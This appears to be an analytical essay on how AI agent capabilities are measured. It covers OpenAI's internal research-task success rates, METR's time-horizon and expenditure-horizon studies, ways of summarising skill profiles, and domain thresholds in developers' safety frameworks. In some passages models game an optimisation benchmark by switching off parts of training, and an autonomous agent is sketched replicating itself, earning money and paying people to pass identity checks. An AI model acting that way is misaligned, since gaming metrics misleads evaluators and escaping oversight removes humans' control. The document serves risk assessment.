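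In a typical failed run on DeepSWE before training, the model passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. A pass-or-fail score counts such a run the same as one that passed no tests, although a little more training may be enough for the model to succeed. Evaluators who want to know how capable users could make a model with further training should also look at partial scores.

Tuning can also raise a model's whole profile. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a team at Huawei Cloud tuned an open model with 30 billion parameters, raising its pass rate on a broad set of difficult agent tasks from 9.16% to 37.11%. The model improved in 76 of 90 domains and overtook a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. The team designed this benchmark alongside its training data, which may have inflated the result, but the tuned model also improved on three public benchmarks. An evaluator who had tested only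 the original would have badly underestimated what its users could build. Anyone can train an open-weight model this way, so a general test at release measures only what the model can do before further tuning.

Variants for security work may score higher than general models only because they refuse less. Suppose a general model refuses 40% of a set of hacking tasks and solves 80% of the rest, for a total of 48%. A variant with the same skills and no refusals would score 80%. The 32-point difference would come from what the developer permits, and the general model's 48% would underestimate what it could do if someone removed its refusals.

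Combining results from several variants can also mislead. If a developer lists its coding variant's software score next to its general model's office score, the profile may not describe any single model. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, for example, the copy that learned maths by imitation lost much of its ability to follow instructions. A product that sends each request to the right variant could match the combined profile on separate tasks, but a job that mixes coding with office work would also require it to hand work over between models without losing anything.

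### Is code a general skill?

Some researchers would say that a model specialised in code isn't really specialised. Much modern work consists of changing information on computers, and programs can access most of that information. An agent that writes good software can search a thousand files, fill in a spreadsheet or call another company's service, and it can build tools it lacks. On this view, a model that gets better at coding also gets better at every job done on a computer.

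When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox in which it could run its own code, the model wrote a program to find a route through a maze game with guards and patrols. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against the game. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that access to a computer consistently helps strong agent models across varied domains. GPT-5.5 also did most of its work on OSWorld 2.0 through code and direct edits to files.

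The objection is that code gives an agent access to the work but not all the skills the work requires. A program can collect the receipts for an expense claim and fill in the form, but someone still has to read a blurred photograph, decide whether a dinner counts as business and realise that an odd payment calls for a question to the manager. These steps need perception, judgement and social skill. Yin and colleagues' results support the objection for open-ended requests, because the model trained on checkable answers did far worse than one trained on human preferences.

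Perception may be the easiest of these problems for software to reduce. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) describes a single agent that entered four computer-vision competitions, one of which involved finding regions in three-dimensional scenes. The agent kept the same design throughout and used a keyboard and mouse to operate software that the researchers had built for each competition. But it still had to interpret what it saw on the screen, and the results would be stronger evidence for code as a general skill if the agent had written the software itself.

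The objection seems stronger, at least as a claim about today's models. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* proposes a training method that also fits the objection. Models practise on a computer but with general tasks, because software-engineering data alone may be too narrow.

A training experiment could come close to settling the matter. Researchers would take three copies of one model, give one extra training in software engineering, give another the same amount in office work, and leave the third unchanged. All three would then attempt new office tasks with the same tools and token budget. The tasks would fall into three groups: those an agent can finish through files and programs, those that require it to interpret images or a changing screen, and those that depend on asking people questions or judging quality, many of which people would have to mark.

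If code is a general skill, the software copy should improve in all three groups, and by nearly as much as the office copy. If code only provides access, the software copy should improve mainly on the tasks that files and programs can solve. Each group would need several hundred tasks, because with 200 the margin of error on a difference between two copies could be as large as 10 percentage points, more than either software gain in the office-task experiment. Rerunning every copy without the ability to execute code would help explain the result. If the software copy lost its whole advantage, it had learned to use a powerful tool. If it kept some of that advantage, it had probably also learned habits, such as checking its work, that are useful even when there is nothing to program.

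## From test tasks to real research work

AI research is a useful place to check whether results on test tasks hold up in a real job. Researchers write a lot of code, but they also choose questions, launch and watch training runs, interpret results and explain them to colleagues. Agents now do part of this work every day inside AI companies, and OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often they succeed. Anthropic has published much less. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November assessment of its research.

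### What OpenAI measured

The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). It covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents during their work, rather than tasks designed as tests. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, then calculated the share in each group that agents completed without human intervention.

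| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company first made this kind of measurement. An AI agent reviewed records of the tasks and judged whether each one had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The figures count people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. OpenAI then updated its method for the comparison between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the rates in the two reports don't form a single series.

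METR fixes its tasks in advance, times people on many of them and scores every run. OpenAI's approach measures real work without that control, which makes its success rates harder to interpret. For example, leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, clearly succeed at 32 and clearly fail at 38, and the other 30 outcomes are uncertain. The reported rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 32% to 62%. If uncertain outcomes are most common in open-ended work, leaving them out also shifts the sample towards work that is easy to check, which is the main bias of the benchmarks.

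The classifier can also be wrong about the tasks it does judge. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses these mistakes, it will count the task as a success.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be purely a gain in ability. A change in the mix of tasks can exaggerate progress or hide it. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 75% on routine tasks and from 10% to 25% on hard ones. If 80% of the tasks are routine in March but only half are in October, the overall success rate is 50% in both months.

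According to the September report, researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks, which would make progress look slower than it was. But the use of agents also grew notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, where they succeed most often, and this would make progress look faster.

Success rates also depend on how much people help. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. The November rates count only successes without intervention. If the earlier share still applied in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that agents finished more than 70% of these tasks when people could help. The share of successes involving intervention has probably fallen since, but agents likely still succeed much more often with occasional help than alone.

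### A profile inside one job

OpenAI also broke the success rates down by activity, for the period from 1 August to 18 October.

| Activity | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
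| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code is the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The rates for technical questions and environments come from a Russian summary of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar, and these three broad categories may include some of the narrower activities.

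Code is one of the models' strongest domains on the benchmarks, but here most of the lowest rates are for building software. Task length may explain some of this, since checking on a training run probably takes much less time than rewriting part of a serving system. Software changes also have to meet a stricter standard, because they must work with a large body of existing code, whereas a status update can be slightly wrong and still be useful. METR saw models struggle with this kind of context when it asked them to fix problems in its own code.

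The profile helps explain why people remain central to the work. Suppose a project requires an agent to build an environment, launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the results, without help or retries. The agent's success rates on these four activities average about 50%, but if the steps are independent, it completes the whole chain only about 5% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). In practice, a researcher would fix the environment or relaunch the run, and the project would continue.

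These data barely cover the choice of what to work on. OpenAI sorts agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI whose first phase is "Decide", and in the September report high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote. The company's interviews partly fill this gap. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training stages and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named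 for both models.

Even so, agents can be very useful to people who have to correct them. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Even a success rate near 50% can save substantial time. Suppose an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, and the researcher needs 20 minutes to check the result. If the researcher does the task from scratch after every failure, it takes 20 + 0.54 × 180 minutes on average, or just under two hours. The agent saves time as long as checking takes less than about 83 minutes. At a success rate of 25%, the limit would be 45 minutes.

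### Minutes at work, hours on the benchmark

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. By his calculation, agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The figure for Google, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon, is about 9 minutes. He compares these with the horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that horizons double with every 5 points. The expected horizons are about 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and 6 hours for Google (41 times as long).

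According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what this gap means.

The October success rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure. If every task in a band is assumed to have the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), METR's logistic curve can be drawn through the two rates. The same can be done for March.

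| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's partly by luck, because he adjusted his figure upwards and this calculation includes no such adjustment. Both 80% horizons are far below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks. If that also holds for work at OpenAI and Google, a small difference in success rates could separate a 9-minute horizon from a 16-minute one.

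Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In the rough calculation, the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months, while the 50% horizon doubles about every 5 months, close to the pace on METR's chart. That would mean agents can do much longer tasks than before but have become only slightly more reliable on short ones. However, if the rate were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would double every 6 months. Naam's estimate has a better basis because he had monthly figures rather than two pairs of points, but growth at 80% is hard to measure with data like these.

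A longer benchmark horizon is also partly an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the version of METR's chart that Naam shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure, the gap at OpenAI is about 15-fold instead of 33-fold. This may somewhat understate the gap, since OpenAI's agents in October used newer models that might have scored higher on METR's tasks. It may also overstate the gap, because the benchmark estimates describe a particular strong model, while researchers don't use the best model for every task.

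### Whose minutes?

METR's task lengths mostly measure how long the work takes a skilled person who is new to the project. OpenAI's could measure how long it takes a researcher who already knows the code, and who would therefore work much faster. On four repairs to METR's own code, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. Naam acknowledges the problem and estimates the difference at up to tenfold.

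If OpenAI's 16-minute estimate is the time an insider would need, a newcomer would need between 80 minutes and almost 5 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold, and the gap with METR's measured 4 hours to threefold at most. But if the estimates describe a generally skilled programmer, neither gap shrinks.

Ordinary differences in speed between people can't explain nearly as much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, which would slightly widen the gap with real work. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The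 analysis did not test whether METR's stronger baseliners tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that could also change the doubling time.

### Requests nobody could fulfil

Some tasks people give to agents are ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools break. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Naam raised his estimate for OpenAI to allow for them but describes no such adjustment for Google.

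An 80% horizon is very sensitive to hopeless requests. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 on possible tasks, while the share of hopeless requests is the same at every task length.

| Share of hopeless requests | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 2 hours 39 minutes | 10 minutes |
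| 20% | 2 hours 13 minutes | None |

If 20% of requests are hopeless, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them, so no task is short enough for an imperfect agent to reach 80%. Naam writes that the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions. That seems right for the conclusion that agents do worse at work than on benchmarks, but it is more doubtful for a ratio as exact as 33, because a difference of a few percentage points in the share of hopeless requests can halve the horizon.

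A human researcher would also fail at the impossible requests, and would ask about the ambiguous ones. A fairer comparison would give people the same requests and record how often they succeed without consulting the requester. If researchers succeeded only 85% of the time under those conditions, an agent's 80% would look much better.

### A different mix of work

The last major difference is in which tasks are included. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. If the developers guess correctly, the benchmark will show rapid progress. Tasks that will stay out of reach for much longer rarely get into the benchmark, but they do come up in real research and lower the overall success rate there.

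Mixing easy and hard activities also flattens the curve of success against task length, which lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. OpenAI's success rates range from 79% to 25% across activities, so its pooled horizon has the same problem as one that combines software with office work. Agents would be more dependable than the 16-minute figure implies for a team that uses them to watch training runs, and less dependable for one that writes serving code.

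This supports Witkin's complaint that METR's tasks are unrealistic, at least when people use the results to predict how agents will do at work. Naam is right that an agent with a benchmark horizon of several hours can't be trusted with several hours of a researcher's work. His ratios are much weaker evidence that the benchmark measures its own tasks badly, because differences in human time, hopeless requests and the mix of work could explain most of the gap.

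Forecasts depend more on the rate of growth than on the present gap. The gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If the horizon for real research work doubles every four or five months, it will reach today's benchmark estimates in about two years. At 19 months per doubling, it would take about eight years.

### Research with a number to improve

METR has also tried comparing agents with researchers by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and people achieve equal improvements. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. The measure counts partial progress and combines the costs of labour, running the agent and the computing needed for experiments.

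The test is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about the work this took, and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500, a figure METR considers very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

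METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version, a record from March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

At METR's rate, people would achieve a gain of about 1.3% for $3,300 and 4% for $10,000. On a small budget, the better agents can therefore compete with people, but they fall behind when there is more to spend. METR estimates the total human effort in the project at $250,000.

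The highest expenditure horizon is equivalent to about 22 hours of a researcher's time. It can't be compared directly with the 16-minute figure, because an expenditure horizon doesn't require an agent to succeed four times in five. The speedrun also suits agents unusually well, because the goal is a single number and an agent can test each idea by running the program and reading the time.

The agents still had trouble producing original ideas. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project, but he considered most of them adjustments to existing settings. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. Several times, models also took shortcuts that would have been useless in practice, such as switching off parts of the training just before the end.

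METR's test leaves out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all of which came out before The Decoder's article, so the results may not apply well to the agents OpenAI's researchers were using in October. The test also covers only agents that work alone. A researcher who knows when to use an agent might get more done for the same money than either would separately. METR doesn't assume this, because in some of its earlier work people with AI tools did worse than people without them.

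### Work that experts have to judge

In their update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues turned to research work that has no metric for models to improve. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. A program can check whether an evaluation's code runs, but it can't judge whether the evaluation is worth running. The task is close to METR's own work, so its researchers know what makes a design useful. A useful design has to measure something important, be hard to cheat on and remain informative as models improve.

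According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results could be true if the bar is for basic competence, since a competent design may still add nothing to the evaluations METR already has. The results don't show that models can't design evaluations at all, or that they can now replace the people who do.

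In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5, and the November task probably uses the same kind of material. The skill matters for research because people often have to decide whether an argument is sound before anyone can run an experiment. It is hard to measure because the only answer key is other people's ratings. If experts disagree about an argument, a model's rating that differs from their average may be a mistake or may be defensible.

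Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Human scoring is slow and expensive, and the judges' standards may change as they see better work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

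## When peak, average or weakest skill decides a risk judgement

A developer has to decide from dozens of scores whether a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing serving code. Either score, the average, or none of these could matter for a given danger, depending on which skills a model would need to cause the harm and whether people or tools could make up for the ones it lacks.

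### Five ways to combine a profile

The two invented models from earlier both average 60% across the five domains. Model A succeeds at 60% of tasks in every domain. Model B succeeds at 95% of tasks in software engineering, 80% in security, 60% in data analysis, 40% in research planning and 25% in office administration.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% | 60% | Unrelated tasks arrive from all five domains in equal numbers |
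| Maximum | 60% | 95% | One skill is enough, and the user can choose which |
| Minimum | 60% | 25% | The weakest skill limits everything else |
| Geometric mean | 60% | 54% | Skills depend on each other, but not completely |
| Chain of five steps | 7.8% | 4.6% | A job needs every skill once, with no second tries |

The mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, point for point. That suits a company that only cares how many tasks get done in total, but not a job in which a failure at one step ruins the rest. The geometric mean is the success rate that, repeated at all five steps of the chain, would give the same chance of finishing.

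The chain figures depend on the steps being independent. If some jobs are hard at every step and others are easy at every step, a model finishes more jobs than those figures indicate. But it can't finish more jobs than it passes at its weakest step, so its lowest score is the upper limit for the chain, which is 60% for model A and 25% for model B.

Small changes in the conditions matter more than the choice between the models.

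| Conditions for the chain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No help and no second tries | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Two tries at every step | 42% | 23% |
| A person does the weakest step | 13% | 18% |
| A person does the two weakest steps | 22% | 46% |

The second row assumes that the model can tell when a step has failed, and the last two rows assume that the person always succeeds. Model B is the worse of the two models when it works alone, but the better one once a person takes over its office administration. A test with no human help would therefore rank the models in the wrong order for judging the risk from a criminal who is willing to do some of the work.

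A low success rate can also be misleading when somebody can repeat the whole job. With a hundred independent attempts, model B has a 99% chance of completing the chain at least once. That is useless for filing an expense claim, because most of the claims would be wrong. It may be enough for an attack that only has to work once, unless the failed attempts alert the defenders.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

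Taking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate a model's peak skill, a bias that averaging the scores avoids. Reporting the best of several scaffolds inflates a score for the same reason. Suppose a model is equally good in ten domains, and each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is about what 100 tasks give at a success rate near 50%. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors, or about 7.7 points, above the true value, and the lowest will be the same amount below it.

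This makes flat profiles look uneven. An evaluator who tested model A with the same precision would on average find a best domain at about 66% and a worst at about 54%, although the true rate is 60% in both. The bias shrinks when one domain really is far ahead. Model B leads by 15 points in software, so its measured peak would be almost exactly right.

Bias of this kind can trigger safeguards unnecessarily. If a model's true success rate is 50% in each of ten domains and the developer acts when any score passes 60%, the chance of a false alarm is about 21%. Retesting the top-scoring domain on fresh tasks removes the bias, as held-out tasks do for scaffolds. If the developer acts only when the scores on both tests exceed 60%, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.5%.

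Poor elicitation, by contrast, can hide a model's real peak. If an evaluator used a weak scaffold, that peak may be well above the measured one, and retesting with the same scaffold would not reveal it. For a dangerous skill, this error seems more worrying than a few points of selection bias. A developer could reasonably accept some false alarms and then spend its testing budget on the domains with the highest scores.

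### A definition of AGI as a worked profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) published a real profile that shows how much the choice of summary can matter. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, they use ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human test scores. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total. The table converts their points for each ability into a percentage.

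| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Mean ("AGI Score")** | 27% | 57% |

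GPT-5's maximum score across abilities is 100%, its mean is 57% and its minimum is zero. An overall score of 100% would require full marks in every ability, so all three summaries would agree. The 2026 paper *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the definition of AGI as parity across the whole profile, which GPT-5 does not reach. Below 100%, using the mean requires an assumption about which strengths can offset which weaknesses, and the definition alone doesn't supply one.

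Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mean can make a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. His alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The scores for the n abilities are s₁ to sₙ. The formula gives the ordinary mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean at p = −1, and the lowest score as p approaches −∞. The lower p is, the more a weak score pulls down the result. For GPT-5, Fourati gets 58% with the ordinary mean (one percentage point above the published total), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. His average over all exponents between −1 and 1 is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

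The 16% is less informative than it looks because it depends mostly on a value that nobody measured. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. He describes this as a minimal detectable level of competence, but no practical test could tell a success rate of one in a million from zero. If the floor were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%.

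Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because ARC-AGI-2 uses an unrelated scale, and GPT-5 would have scored higher on it if the puzzles had been easier.

His simulation of a better memory is more useful. Raising GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0% to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary mean, but would lift the geometric mean from 16% to roughly 55%. If abilities depend on each other, a modest improvement in memory should therefore matter far more than the AGI Score implies.

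The tools available to a model partly determine whether its skills depend on each other in this way. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. He observes that current models "fake persistence" by using very long inputs or retrieving stored documents. Such workarounds may not count as memory when defining intelligence, but for a risk judgement it hardly matters whether an agent remembers a stolen password or looks it up in a file.

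The GPT-5 profile is now old. GPT-5 is far from the strongest model today, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published a year earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their overall score doesn't directly predict automation, because it measures cognitive abilities and not economically valuable know-how. The profile is most useful here as a warning that the same results can give an overall score of 57% or zero, depending on how they are combined.

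### Which skills each danger needs

The risk of misuse in a single field depends on the model's ability in that field. Someone who wants to break into a company's network needs a model that can attack networks, but can rent the servers, choose the victim and sell the stolen data themselves, so the model's weakness at office work offers almost no protection. UK AISI's security results are therefore much more relevant to this risk than any average over ten domains. A model that is superb at mathematics but poor at security is not much help to a hacker, so peak skill is the relevant measure only if the dangerous field is the model's strongest.

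Even within one field, a task may require several skills. A cyberattack, for example, can require finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and staying hidden afterwards. If the attacker can do two of these and the model can do the third, the model's best skill decides the outcome. A novice who can do none of them needs the model to do all three, so its weakest skill decides. The same model can therefore make experts much more dangerous and beginners only slightly more so, or the reverse if experts already have every skill it offers.

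To survive without human help, an AI agent needs many skills, from earning money to installing copies of itself on new machines. An agent that lacks one of them will eventually get stuck, which suggests that its weakest skill determines the risk. But most steps can be done in more than one way. If an agent has three independent ways to earn money and each works 20% of the time, at least one works 49% of the time. Testing only one of them would make earning money look much harder for the agent than it is.

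An agent can also get help from people who don't know they are giving it, or who don't care. For example, an agent that can't pass an identity check might pay someone to do it. Scoring the agent at zero for failing the check would correctly measure its own ability but underestimate what it could achieve with help. An assisted evaluation would show how much help the agent needs. To assess this risk, the evaluator should also record what that help would cost and whether the person giving it would be likely to become suspicious.

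Automated AI research depends most on the slowest step, because researchers still have to wait for the parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up. If work consists of steps that follow one another, the total speed-up is

1 / (share₁ / speed-up₁ + share₂ / speed-up₂ + …)

where each share is the part of the original time that a step took. Suppose coding took half the time and AI makes it ten times faster, while everything else becomes only 1.2 times faster. The whole job is then 2.1 times faster, not the 5.6 that an ordinary average of the two speed-ups would suggest. Even with instant coding, the figure would be 2.4. A further improvement in the model's strongest skill would add very little.

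Thomas Kwa of METR has applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) agrees that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concludes, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. (He notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.)

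If researchers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and every project needed a fixed ratio of code to other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers have changed how they work, perhaps by trying many ideas in code instead of thinking longer about a few. A reader's comment on Kwa's post describes a less impressive version of this, in which people test more product ideas at lower cost but find good ones about as often as before. In that case, much of the extra code adds little, and the slow step is having good ideas.

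### From an autonomy category to thresholds by domain

The first safety frameworks from the big developers treated general autonomy as a separate danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 included "model autonomy" as one of four tracked categories. OpenAI rated each model in every category and would release only those that rated "medium" or lower in all four after safeguards were in place, so in effect the highest rating decided whether a model could be released.

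Since then, all three of the best-known frameworks have moved towards particular fields.

| Developer | Early treatment of autonomy | Later thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Model autonomy", one of four categories (2023) | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement (2025) |
| Anthropic | "Low-level autonomous capabilities" could trigger stronger safeguards (2023) | Weapons of mass destruction and AI research, with autonomy as a checkpoint for further tests (2024) |
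| Google DeepMind | "Autonomy", one of four domains (2024) | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research, with a separate approach to misalignment (2025) |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to "research categories", which OpenAI studies but sets no thresholds for. OpenAI tracks a category only if it meets several conditions, including that the harm is plausible, severe and measurable. The harm from general autonomy is hard to measure. A high score in security also suggests restricting who can use the model for hacking, whereas a high score for general autonomy doesn't suggest any particular safeguard.

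The frameworks still cover autonomy, now as part of the definitions for each field. In OpenAI's 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Google DeepMind similarly assesses how far a model could automate AI research. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, which is close to a time horizon. Reaching it led to more tests, not directly to stronger safeguards.

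OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company restricted the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This decision was based on one domain, so the case for the restrictions would have been the same if Astra's partial score on long office tasks had been 30% or 95% instead of 72.6%. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the framework may change soon.

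For AI research, thresholds depend more on the pace of progress than on test scores. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the "High" level at a model that helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI's internal poll of researchers asked about nearly the same comparison. The "Critical" level includes a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. These definitions cover every step of the work, including the slow ones, but a task suite can't show whether a model meets them.

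The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not keep its models safe. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that such promises made little sense for one company "if competitors are blazing ahead." A disputed measurement is therefore now less likely to stop a project by itself.

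### Has Anthropic's research doubled in speed?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is reached when AI speeds up the work enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in an August 2026 risk report that it hadn't reached this point. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Anthropic then invited METR to examine the claim. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and saw training data, computing figures and results for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members.

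In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it by itself. AI can double the pace of research without replacing any people, even if they remain the slowest step.

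The main public evidence in the new assessment is a trend line fitted to Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also reflects doubts about what the scores mean.

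The threshold of 2 is well inside both ranges, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Rodriguez points out that the margin is small, since the August report put the speed-up below 2 and METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. No benchmark is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The threshold concerns progress caused by AI, and METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made research about 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to have doubled it. However, METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and its researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. According to Zvi, she bases this on both METR's report and the wording of Anthropic's policy.

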